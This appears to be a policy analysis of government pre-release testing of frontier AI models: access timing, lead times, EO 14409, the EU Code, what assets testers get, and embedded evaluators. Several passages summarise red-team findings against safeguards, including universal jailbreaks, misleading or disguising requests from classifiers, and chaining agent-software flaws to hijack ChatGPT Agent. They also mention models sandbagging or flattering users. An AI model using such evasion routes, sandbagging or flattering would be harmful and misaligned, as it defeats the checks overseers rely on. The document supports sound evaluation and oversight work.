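On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. ITPro linked the request to these three models, but neither company confirmed to ITPro that it had withheld them from AISI.

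An unnamed senior US official explained to Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September. The official's account is consistent with that test if the policy was for American testers to go first and the British to follow when they had finished.

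Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". It gave AISI no explanation, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

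The British government avoided criticising anyone in public. De Zoete wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic had not singled out AISI. A spokesperson for AISI told ITPro that AI's risks "do not stop at national borders". The Financial Times reported that officials privately feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

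People outside government disagreed about what the episode meant. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thought it was only the beginning, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the episode a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex objected that developers could choose whether to take part, and wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. The Next Web suggested that Mythos 5.1 might be a single exception, and that Anthropic's next frontier model would show whether it was. However, the unnamed official described a standing policy, which makes a single exception unlikely.

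The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. The next day Narayan, by then the AI minister, announced that AISI would be able to test leading models before release. He credited discussions with the US government and a recent summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives. The Trump administration does not appear to have explained publicly why it changed its mind. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

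Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days. This matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's report. By early December AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI was therefore still working with OpenAI's newest models, but this does not show whether it will get Anthropic's next restricted model before launch.

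The dispute also shows how uncertain estimates of coverage can be. Of five models from September (GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna), AISI received Astra early and did not receive Mythos 5.1. Its coverage was 20% if it received none of the other three before release, and 80% if it received all three. The press reports suggest the lower figure, but neither company has confirmed it.

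### Can one government test for another?

One government's tests could arguably serve several countries. If American testers show that a model can break into a certain kind of network, the model can also break into that kind of network in Britain. Repeating the test takes up the developer's time, and any extra copy of an unreleased model has to be protected too. The American and British institutes have already run a joint test, so in principle they could divide the work and share the results.

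This arrangement works only if the government that did the testing shares its findings. Otherwise, an American test adds nothing to what British officials know. Under EO 14409 the cyber results are classified, and CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026. Britain may receive some findings privately, but no one outside government can check this.

A second team may also find flaws that the first one missed. In an invented example, two teams each miss a particular serious flaw 30% of the time. If their chances of missing it are independent, both miss it only 9% of the time. Real teams are not fully independent. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several national institutes and evaluators, including some in the United States, use AISI's testing software, Inspect. Teams that share tools may miss the same flaws. Even so, AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI, and recent documents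 from OpenAI and Anthropic list vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Replacing AISI's tests with American ones would probably mean missing some vulnerabilities.

The American official's reason for going first is also an argument against substituting American testing for British testing. If early access lets the United States secure its systems before others get the model, Britain has the same reason to want it. A report from Washington on what the model can do would not show the weak points in a British hospital network. Narayan said in his October speech that two British government pilots had already used frontier AI to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

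Testing an older version is also a poor substitute for testing the newest one. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks but still had no access to Mythos 5.1, The Next Web reported. ENISA could learn a lot about the model family, but not what had changed in Mythos 5.1.

Britain cannot insist on better terms because AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that giving it that power would require legislation. Even a British law might not help if the US government forbade exporting the models. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* cites the summer's export controls on Anthropic's models as evidence that decisions made abroad can quickly change what is available in Britain.

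Coverage should therefore be a separate figure for each government, with a note of whether a government without access received another's findings. The order of testing also matters. If American testers must go first, Britain's AISI might get the model only a day before release, which would still count as access but would not leave enough time for a serious test.

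## When access begins and how long it lasts

The phrase "early access" doesn't specify which release the access came before. A new model normally reaches people in stages. The developer's own staff use it first, then selected partners, then perhaps a wider group in a limited preview, and finally the public.

Suppose a developer gives a government institute access to a model on 1 April. The institute's lead time is the number of days between the start of its access and a named event, so it depends on the event that officials choose:

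| Event | Date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Staff begin using the model for ordinary work | 1 March | −31 days |
| Trusted partners receive it | 15 April | 14 days |
| A limited preview opens | 1 May | 30 days |
| Anyone can use it | 1 June | 61 days |

The developer could truthfully advertise two months of early access, even though its staff had been using the model for a month when the testers received it, and its partners received it two weeks after the testers did.

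Anthropic released Mythos in stages like these. It gave the model to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026 and to about 200 on 2 June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company said in late May that all its customers would get Mythos in the coming weeks. A tester who first received the model on 1 May would have had it later than the first partners but more than a month before ordinary customers.

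The best event to count from depends on the danger officials are worried about. Public release matters most if the worry is misuse by many criminals, but internal use matters more if it is a model acting against its instructions, because an agent can do damage on its developer's network before any outsider has used it. Officials who record the date of every stage can calculate all four lead times later.

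### What the 30 days in EO 14409 are counted from

Under the Federal Register text of EO 14409, the government's access period of up to 30 days ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Skadden notes that, under the order, this narrower release would follow the government's access, instead of an immediate public one. Some press reports, including TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order*, described the period as up to 30 days before public release.

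Testing can therefore start much more than 30 days before the public launch. If trusted partners then have exclusive access for six weeks, the public gets the model up to 72 days after the government does. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that this can make the practical delay to the open market longer than the review. Government testers could use the partner phase for more work, but the order does not say whether their access continues once partners have the model.

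The words "up to" set a maximum but no minimum. A developer that gives the government two days of access stays within the 30-day limit, so an official who reports that every developer respected the limit hasn't told the public how long testers had. The period is also counted back from the planned release date. If a developer then releases the model a week early, testers lose a week, and officials would see this only if they recorded both the planned and actual dates.

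Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explains that the 30-day review applies only to models that meet the threshold. Officials therefore have to run the classified test on a model before they know whether the review applies to it. The order also does not say whether this test uses up some of the 30 days.

### Lead time and the working window

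Testers can't spend the whole lead time testing. Their working window is what remains after set-up, retesting and reporting. In an invented example, an institute receives a model 30 calendar days before release. That period holds about 21 working days. The testers need 4 days to connect the model to their tools and fix faults in the set-up. Halfway through, the developer sends a new checkpoint, and they spend 3 days repeating the most important tests. Writing the report and waiting for the developer's reply takes another 5 days:

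21 − 4 − 3 − 5 = 9 working days

A minister could announce a month of access when the testers had less than two weeks for new tests. Some of this work can overlap, since one person can write while another tests, but a small team can overlap less of it.

Both parties also need to agree on when access begins. The fairest starting point is probably the first day testers can run a complete task on the right version of the model. If the developer sends a password on Monday but the connection fails until Thursday, access begins on Thursday. Any later days when the connection fails should also be excluded from the total.

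A long testing window is worth little if the tested model differs greatly from the released one. The simplest check is whether the developer released exactly the version that was tested. If not, officials can record how many days of further training or adjustment separated the two versions, and rerun a short, fixed set of tasks on the released model. A large change in the score means the earlier results came from a materially different model. This check also gives developers less reason to hand over a very early checkpoint just to lengthen the lead time.

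The other date to record is the day the developer decides to release the model. The testers' findings can affect that decision only in the days between their report and the decision. Companies often prepare launches long in advance, so a report that arrives a week before launch may still come after the decision. Developers would have to supply this date, because outsiders see only the launch.

### The joint tests of late 2024

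The American and British institutes, both then called AI Safety Institutes, published two joint pre-deployment tests at the end of 2024. The dates come from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*:

| Model | Findings reach the developer | Public release | Public report | Access period |
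|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Before release | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | "Limited" |
| OpenAI o1 | Before release | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | "Limited" |

Neither summary gives the number of days between the findings and the release, so readers know only that the findings came first. The public could read about the Claude tests 28 days after that model's release and about the o1 tests 13 days after its release.

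The technical reports explain how the testers spent their time, only part of which went to the full tests. For Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) first ran trial versions of their tests on a small set of tasks and checked the results by hand for faults that might have made the model appear weaker than it was. They then adjusted the prompts and the software, ran the full tests, reviewed the results and wrote the report.

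The developer gave the institutes an unfinished version of o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its answers (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Staff changed their software so that the model could recover from errors, then ran all the tests. Some faults remained, so they made more changes and ran all the tests again. This used up testing time, and the institutes still thought that a version better adapted to tools might score higher. The version they tested also lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. The institutes tested what o1 could do and made no claims about other versions.

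Both teams thought they needed longer. They expected users to discover more ways to improve the models' performance and, in Claude's case, to get past its safeguards. They planned more extensive tests after release. Their caution was sensible, but they could also have published the number of days they had. This would have helped readers judge how cautiously to treat each result, without revealing anything about the models.

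### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside groups had for safety testing from months to days (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the new o3 model had days, and that sources attributed the change to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

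The newspaper's sources were anonymous, but METR, an evaluator that OpenAI often works with, described the same problem openly. It suggested that it had little time to test o3, according to *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

Fewer days do not necessarily mean less testing, because testers who have built a set of automated tasks can run hundreds at once and finish in a day what used to take weeks. But they need enough staff and computing power to do this, and the Financial Times's sources said that resources had fallen too. Automated tests also mostly find the problems their designers thought of. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*.

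These reports concern OpenAI's own testing and its private evaluators more than its government agreements. They still matter to governments, because a developer that gives its own safety staff only a few days to test a model is unlikely to delay a launch for an outside institute.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Five months later, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused the company of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The dispute was partly about who had tested the model before the public could use it.

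PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* reports that Google released the March version as "Experimental" and published its safety report, or model card, 22 days later, on 16 April. The card came out alongside a "Preview" version that PauseAI considers essentially the same model. The card did not mention outside testing until 28 April, when Google added a reference to external testers without naming them.

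Google later told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. A Google spokesperson had also said that the model was tested before release, which may be true of the company's own tests and perhaps of some outside ones. But Google gave AISI the model only after releasing it on 25 March.

Google might have been able to describe AISI's work as pre-deployment testing if it had counted from a launch later than the experimental one. That would have been misleading, because the public was already using the model in March. A release labelled "experimental" or "preview" should count as deployment if anyone can sign up.

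Baroness Kidron, one of the lawmakers quoted in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), argued that voluntary promises work only if they are transparent, and that people need to know the timeline and who did the testing. Google could have disclosed both in March without publishing any test results.

The same problem arose more recently with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. AISI did not get access before the partner release, though it could still get access before a public release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* explains that a later review can find faults, but that AISI was absent while Anthropic could still change the safeguards before launch. A year earlier, Anthropic had said that it gave government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development.

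### 90, 30 or 14 days

The draft of EO 14409 that Trump declined to sign in May 2026 allowed the government up to 90 days. Some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows 30. Mondaq called the reduction from 90 days to 30 the most significant change in the final version, and a compromise between people in the administration who worried about national security and others who opposed regulation.

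The invented institute from earlier shows what each period would give testers. The 12 days for set-up, retesting and reporting stay the same. The last column assumes that one developer launches a new model every 21 days and that every model gets a full review:

| Access period | Working days | Working window | Reviews open at once, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 64 | 52 days | 4.3 |
| 30 days | 21 | 9 days | 1.4 |
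| 14 days | 10 | None (2 days short) | 0.7 |

Tripling the access period from 30 days to 90 makes the working window almost six times as long. The GPT-4 tester's account supports the longer period. If a dangerous ability takes 60 days to appear, a 30-day review would miss it, but a 90-day review would find it with a month left to respond. A longer period also gives more time to prepare defences. The order created a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes, and its staff could fix more flaws before anyone else had the model.

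Several people in the industry told Gold that developers' main argument for a shorter review was the pace of progress. The 21-day interval in the table is the actual gap between Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and OpenAI followed Astra with two more GPT-6 models even sooner. At that pace, a team with 90 days for each model would be reviewing four of Anthropic's models at any time, and a company would often finish its next model before the review of the last one ended.

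Two releases three weeks apart do not establish an average, and many releases are smaller versions of a known model that would never reach the order's threshold. The argument about pace is therefore weaker for the few models the order covers than for an agreement that promises a full test of every release.

A 90-day review also has a drawback for security, because the trusted partners have to wait for the government to finish. Every extra week of testing could delay their work on protecting critical infrastructure by a week. Meanwhile, competitors catch up. Open-weight models recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and three months would be a large part of that lead.

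David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned the president that the measure would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China, according to press reports that TAG24 cited. Fourteen days would not have fully satisfied that objection. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, welcomed the order but wanted the government to have the power to block a dangerous release. A longer voluntary review would not provide that power.

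The main argument for 30 days is that both sides could accept it. It gives a prepared team enough time for a useful test, while 14 days would be enough only if the team had done most of the set-up in advance. Nobody appears to have based the 30-day figure on evidence about how long testing takes.

Testers could easily collect evidence on whether the access period is long enough by recording the day on which they made each serious finding. If most findings come in the first week and almost none in the last, the period is long enough for the methods they have. If they are still finding serious faults at a steady rate when access ends, more time would probably reveal more. After 20 or 30 reviews, officials could set the period from their own records. They could also set different periods for different models, with a long one for a model much more capable than its predecessor and a few days for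 a minor update. A guaranteed minimum of 14 days might be more useful to testers than a maximum of 90, because a maximum doesn't guarantee them any time.

### Twenty working days in the EU Code

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, is more precise. It requires signatories to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most of the risks and methods it covers. It also entitles independent external evaluators to adequate time.

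The 20 days are an example, not a fixed minimum, because the time needed depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. A signatory could justify a shorter test if the method is familiar. It can also go without external evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluators.

The figure of 20 working days is still a useful yardstick for the American and British agreements. It covers set-up and testing but not the time for a developer to read the report and respond. Adding the 5 days for reporting and reply from the invented example brings the total to 25 working days, or 35 calendar days. The longest period that EO 14409 describes would be slightly shorter than that, and a typical one could be much shorter because the order sets no minimum.

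Industry critics objected that the draft Code's provisions on sufficient time and support for external evaluators went far beyond existing practice. Their objection had some basis, since some outside evaluators had less than a week or no access before release, though others had more than 20 working days. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) nevertheless used these provisions as a reference when it compared outside testing at eight developers, including companies in China.

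### Access after release

A model may become a different product within months of being tested. The developer can train it further, connect it to new tools, change its instructions or loosen a filter without changing its name. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the two institutes tested in 2024 was an update of a model released that June. It solved 47% of the British institute's general reasoning tasks, while the best of the three older models in the comparison, one of which was the June version, solved 35%. A government that had tested only the June version would therefore have underestimated the model that people were using under the same name in November.

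People can also learn to do more with a model after launch, even if the model itself does not change. Users find better prompts and build better software around it, and attackers share ways to defeat its safeguards. An evaluator who returns after three months can test the model using methods that were not available before launch.

According to the law firm Burges Salmon, continuing access also helps developers fix faults faster. Testers who keep a working connection don't have to repeat the set-up for each version.

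The share of days on which the version in public use was one that testers had examined is a better measure of access after release than the number of updates they examined. Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 January and updates it on 1 March, 1 July and 1 October. The institute tests the original before release and finishes testing the July update on 20 July, but does not test the other two updates.

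- Before the first release, coverage is 100%.
- Over the year, the institute has tested two of four versions, or 50%.
- The public used a tested version for 59 days at the start of the year and 72 days from 21 July to 30 September, which is 131 of 365 days, or 36%.

All three figures describe the same work. The last is the best measure of how long the public used a model that the government had not examined, but it gives a trivial correction the same weight as a major upgrade. The developer and the institute should therefore agree in advance which changes require a new test. These might include further training, access to new tools and weaker safeguards.

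For everything else, the institute could run a short automatic test on each version and do a full one only if the score changed by more than an agreed amount. The EU Code has a comparable shortcut, which lets a developer treat a model as similarly safe to an earlier one only if, among other conditions, its scores on quick tests are at most negligibly higher. A short test can miss a new ability that none of its questions cover, so the institute would still need to fully test a random selection of updates whose scores had not changed.

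Even a good testing plan fails if the institute doesn't know about an update. Developers would have to announce each one, ideally before customers receive it, and officials could then record the days between the update and the end of the test. In the example, the institute took 20 days to test the July update. If the March update went untested because the developer didn't announce it, the developer was responsible, and hiring more testers would not have helped.

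## What testers are given to work with

Two institutes can have the same number of days with a model and learn very different things. One may receive only the finished product, while the other also gets a version that doesn't refuse requests, documents on how the safeguards work and contacts on the developer's staff. A developer can provide ten main assets:

| Asset | What testers can learn from it | What stays hidden without it |
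|---|---|---|
| Released product | What a customer or attacker can get from it | How the model and its safeguards behave together |
| Reduced-safeguard model | What the model can do when nothing blocks it | Whether a refusal conceals an ability |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it failed, refused or held back | The steps that led to an answer |
| Output probabilities | How likely a particular answer is | Answers too rare to turn up in a sample |
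| Permission to train the model further | Which abilities some extra training brings out | Abilities that prompts don't reach |
| Internal activations or weights | What the model represents internally | Faults that no tested input triggers |
| Tools and surrounding software | What the model can do as an agent | Whether a low score is due to a poor set-up |
| Design documents for the safeguards | Where the defences are likely to be weak | Why an attack failed |
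| Training information | What the model may have learned | Whether a high score comes from memorised questions |
| Incident records and staff | What has gone wrong and how the company makes decisions | Ignored rules and overlooked models |

### The product and the model underneath

Anyone can get black-box access to a released product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this level of access, because the results show how the system would behave in practice. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that safeguards can hide what the model can do, and that query limits can leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics.

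Testers need both the product and a version of it without safeguards. Suppose the product correctly answers 2 of 50 questions about a dangerous subject. If the version without safeguards answers 40 correctly, the model has dangerous knowledge and the safeguards block most of it. If that version also answers only 2, the model has little such knowledge. Testers who had only the product would see the same score in both cases. They still need the product to measure how well it resists an attack.

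Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Charnock and colleagues explain that testers can use it to tell whether a model refused a task or really failed at it. Testers may also find dangerous plans in it. However, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) write in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how they reached them. Reasoning that looks harmless therefore does little to show that a model is safe, though alarming reasoning is a good reason to investigate.

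Output probabilities help testers measure rare behaviour. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and then selects one. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who tries 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. A tester who has the probabilities can calculate how likely the answer is, without having to see it, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works only for answers the tester has thought of.

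### Training the model and looking inside it

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the ability to carry them out may remain. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples removed almost all of a model's safety measures. Testers who are allowed to fine-tune a model, which means training it further, can therefore see what a thief could do with stolen weights. Fine-tuning is also the right test for a model that customers may fine-tune themselves. If customers can't alter the model, this test shows the worst case rather than the usual one.

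Activations are the numbers that a model computes as it processes an input. With access to them and to the weights, testers can calculate gradients, which show what small changes would most affect the output. Using gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail is much more efficient than guessing. Testers can also alter the activations directly, which sometimes exposes faults that are hard to trigger with ordinary inputs.

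Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter its users by adapting its answers to their politics. A black-box tester can only compare the answers the model gives to users who say they are liberal with those it gives to users who say they are conservative. A tester with access to the model's activations can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from them. If the program can't, the model probably has no internal record of the user's politics, which is stronger evidence that it isn't adapting its answers than finding that the answers are similar.

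Such methods might also reveal sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. But they are still imperfect, and most of the evidence for them comes from open-weight models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tested a closed model with full internal access.

### The software, the documents and the people

Testers who know the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can check whether a failure comes from it. They also need to test the model together with its software. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when software lets it use many tools in a long task.

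Design documents help testers decide where to look for weaknesses. Many safeguards are classifiers, programs that score text for signs of danger and block it above a certain score. Testers learn little if they see only that an attempt was blocked. If they can also see the score, they can tell that a change in wording that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.60 has brought the attack closer to success.

Information about how a model was trained helps testers predict what it has learned and check whether its training data included their test questions. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that appeared to have given evaluators more than general information about this data, such as which topics it excluded and which potentially dangerous ones it included.

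Incident records and interviews help answer questions about the company. A developer may have a well-protected flagship model and a riskier research model that only its staff use. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of judging a company by its best-behaved system. Staff can also tell an auditor whether the company followed its written release rules or made an exception.

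### How much a better test is worth

The main argument for deeper access is that it should reduce false negatives, cases where a test misses a dangerous capability. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a new model has such a capability, and that their test never gives a false alarm. Out of 100 such models, 30 would have the capability:

| Detection rate | Detected | Missed | Clean results | Chance of the capability after a clean result |
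|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 | 18 | 88 | 18 ÷ 88 = about 20% |
| 80% | 24 | 6 | 76 | 6 ÷ 76 = about 8% |

In general, if *p* is the chance before the test and *d* is the detection rate, the chance after a clean result is:

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

A clean result from the weaker test should reassure officials only slightly, because it lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 30% to 20%. To bring that chance below 1%, the test would have to detect about 98% of dangerous models. Repeating the weaker test with more prompts may not help. If it misses a dangerous model because the model refuses every dangerous request, the model may refuse the additional prompts too.

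The 40% and 80% figures are invented. Casper and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues give good reasons to expect that deeper access raises the detection rate, but neither paper measures the increase for a commercial frontier model. An institute could estimate its own rate by planting known abilities in several models and counting how often its testers find them with each set of assets. It could then ask developers for the assets that raised the rate most.

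### Schemes for grading access

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts access into five categories: getting outputs, fine-tuning, inspecting the model's internals, modifying them, and background information such as training data. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers, and found that getting outputs, preferably from a model fine-tuned for the purpose, was enough for many evaluations of the time but might not be enough for future models.

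Casper and colleagues were more critical of black-box testing, in which testers can only enter inputs and see the outputs. They distinguish it from grey-box access, which includes some internal information, and white-box access, which includes everything inside the model. They also describe "outside-the-box" access to code, documents, data and the developer's own test results. A black-box tester can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but can't prove that there are no faults, because nobody can try every input.

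These two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Bucknall and Trager looked at what evaluators were using, while Casper and colleagues asked what they lacked. Evaluators who have only had black-box access would probably have built black-box tests, so the popularity of those tests is weak evidence that they are enough.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, partly to clarify what the EU Code of Practice means by "appropriate" access:

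- **Access Level 1** provides black-box access, including reduced-safeguard versions, checkpoints and written reasoning, with basic information about training. It might suit a minor update.
- **Access Level 2** adds output probabilities, fine-tuning, the classifiers' responses and more detail on the developer's own tests. It might suit a model with a significant jump in ability.
- **Access Level 3** adds activations, gradients, full access to the classifiers and complete internal test reports. It might suit a release decision that depends on the result.

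Testers get at least 20 working days at the two lower levels and more at the highest. Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. They also point out that the parts of an agreement depend on each other. Testers with only a few days can't use a large set of documents, but output probabilities can partly make up for a short test because they give precise results from fewer samples.

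*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence outsiders can have in an auditor's conclusions about a company. At AAL-1, auditors spend between a few weeks and a few months on one system and rely heavily on the company's statements. An AAL-2 audit takes months at least. Auditors interview staff, repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. They can detect carelessness and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud.

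AAL-3 would give auditors full access for several years and the authority to examine anything. AAL-4 would add measures such as unannounced inspections, so that auditors could detect deliberate deception even by a well-resourced company. Neither was feasible in January 2026. The paper estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at AAL-3 or AAL-4, but these figures are very uncertain.

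A high grade in one scheme doesn't guarantee a high grade in the other. Testers at Access Level 3 could study every activation in one model without learning that the developer was using a more dangerous model internally. Auditors would expect to detect a major undisclosed training run only at AAL-3 or above.

The schemes also use the same words for different things. Charnock and colleagues count output probabilities as grey-box access, but *Frontier AI Auditing* includes them in the black-box access of AAL-1. Charnock and colleagues also classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, noted in *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* that access still has no shared working definition. An agreement for "grey-box access" may or may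 not allow testers to fine-tune the model, so it should list the assets by name.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic shared in 2025

On 12 September 2025 both companies published accounts of their work with AISI and CAISI. OpenAI gave AISI models with reduced safeguards, prototypes of its safeguards, internal policies on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for danger. It also turned off some protections so that AISI could test the others separately. The work began in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, with meetings about once a week.

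AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some on universal jailbreaks and others on settings that let malicious content enter or leave the product without triggering the moderation system. OpenAI changed the product's configuration, corrected how it enforced its policies and trained some classifiers further. By the end, testers needed sophisticated techniques to defeat the whole system, and doing so set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

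CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows why testers need access to the software around a model. CAISI found two flaws in that software, which a test of the model alone could not have revealed. Its team first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because other defences blocked them. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time.

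Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its constitutional classifiers, the filters it uses to detect jailbreaks. It also gave them models with protection ranging from none to full, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. Anthropic also shared the design of its safeguards, known vulnerabilities, detailed content rules and live classifier scores.

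The testers found ways to mislead the classifiers with false information and to disguise harmful requests from them. Anthropic patched the first kind of fault and improved detection of the second. After one universal jailbreak, it redesigned part of its safeguards, because blocking only that attack would not have stopped similar ones. When it published the account, it was still using another jailbreak, which the testers had produced with an automated system, to improve its defences.

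Both accounts come from companies with an interest in reporting success, but the AI Security Institute confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST credited CAISI's work with concrete security improvements, but referred readers to the companies' posts for details.

The assets suited the institutes' main question, which was how to defeat the safeguards. Neither company mentioned sharing output probabilities, weights or training data, or letting testers train a model, so the work shows less about whether a model was hiding an ability. The access also did not become a standing right, since a year later AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch.

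### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged on 12 September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would give evaluators similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Six days later Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's. Evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about development and release, and talk to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture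 “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will also work with other developers.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. NPR reported that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies under a separate business relationship. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for evaluators that have no other significant business with AI developers, a standard Accenture does not seem to meet.

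On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that six METR employees had desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or legally protected conversations with lawyers. Anthropic also withholds the models' internal design, though it says it will generally try to share this when the stakes justify it.

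Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews. Those in the middle tier receive more information, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest.

Six people may not be able to use all that access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He preferred the arrangement to nothing, but called it a pilot and wanted the number of evaluators to grow with the models' abilities. His objection is a good one, because evaluators who may open any file but have time for only a small fraction still have to choose which to read. Their published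 report should explain how they chose.

Officials will learn only what such private evaluators, including the four that have agreements with OpenAI, publish or share with them. Embedded evaluators are useful to a government mainly as a precedent for what its own testers could request.

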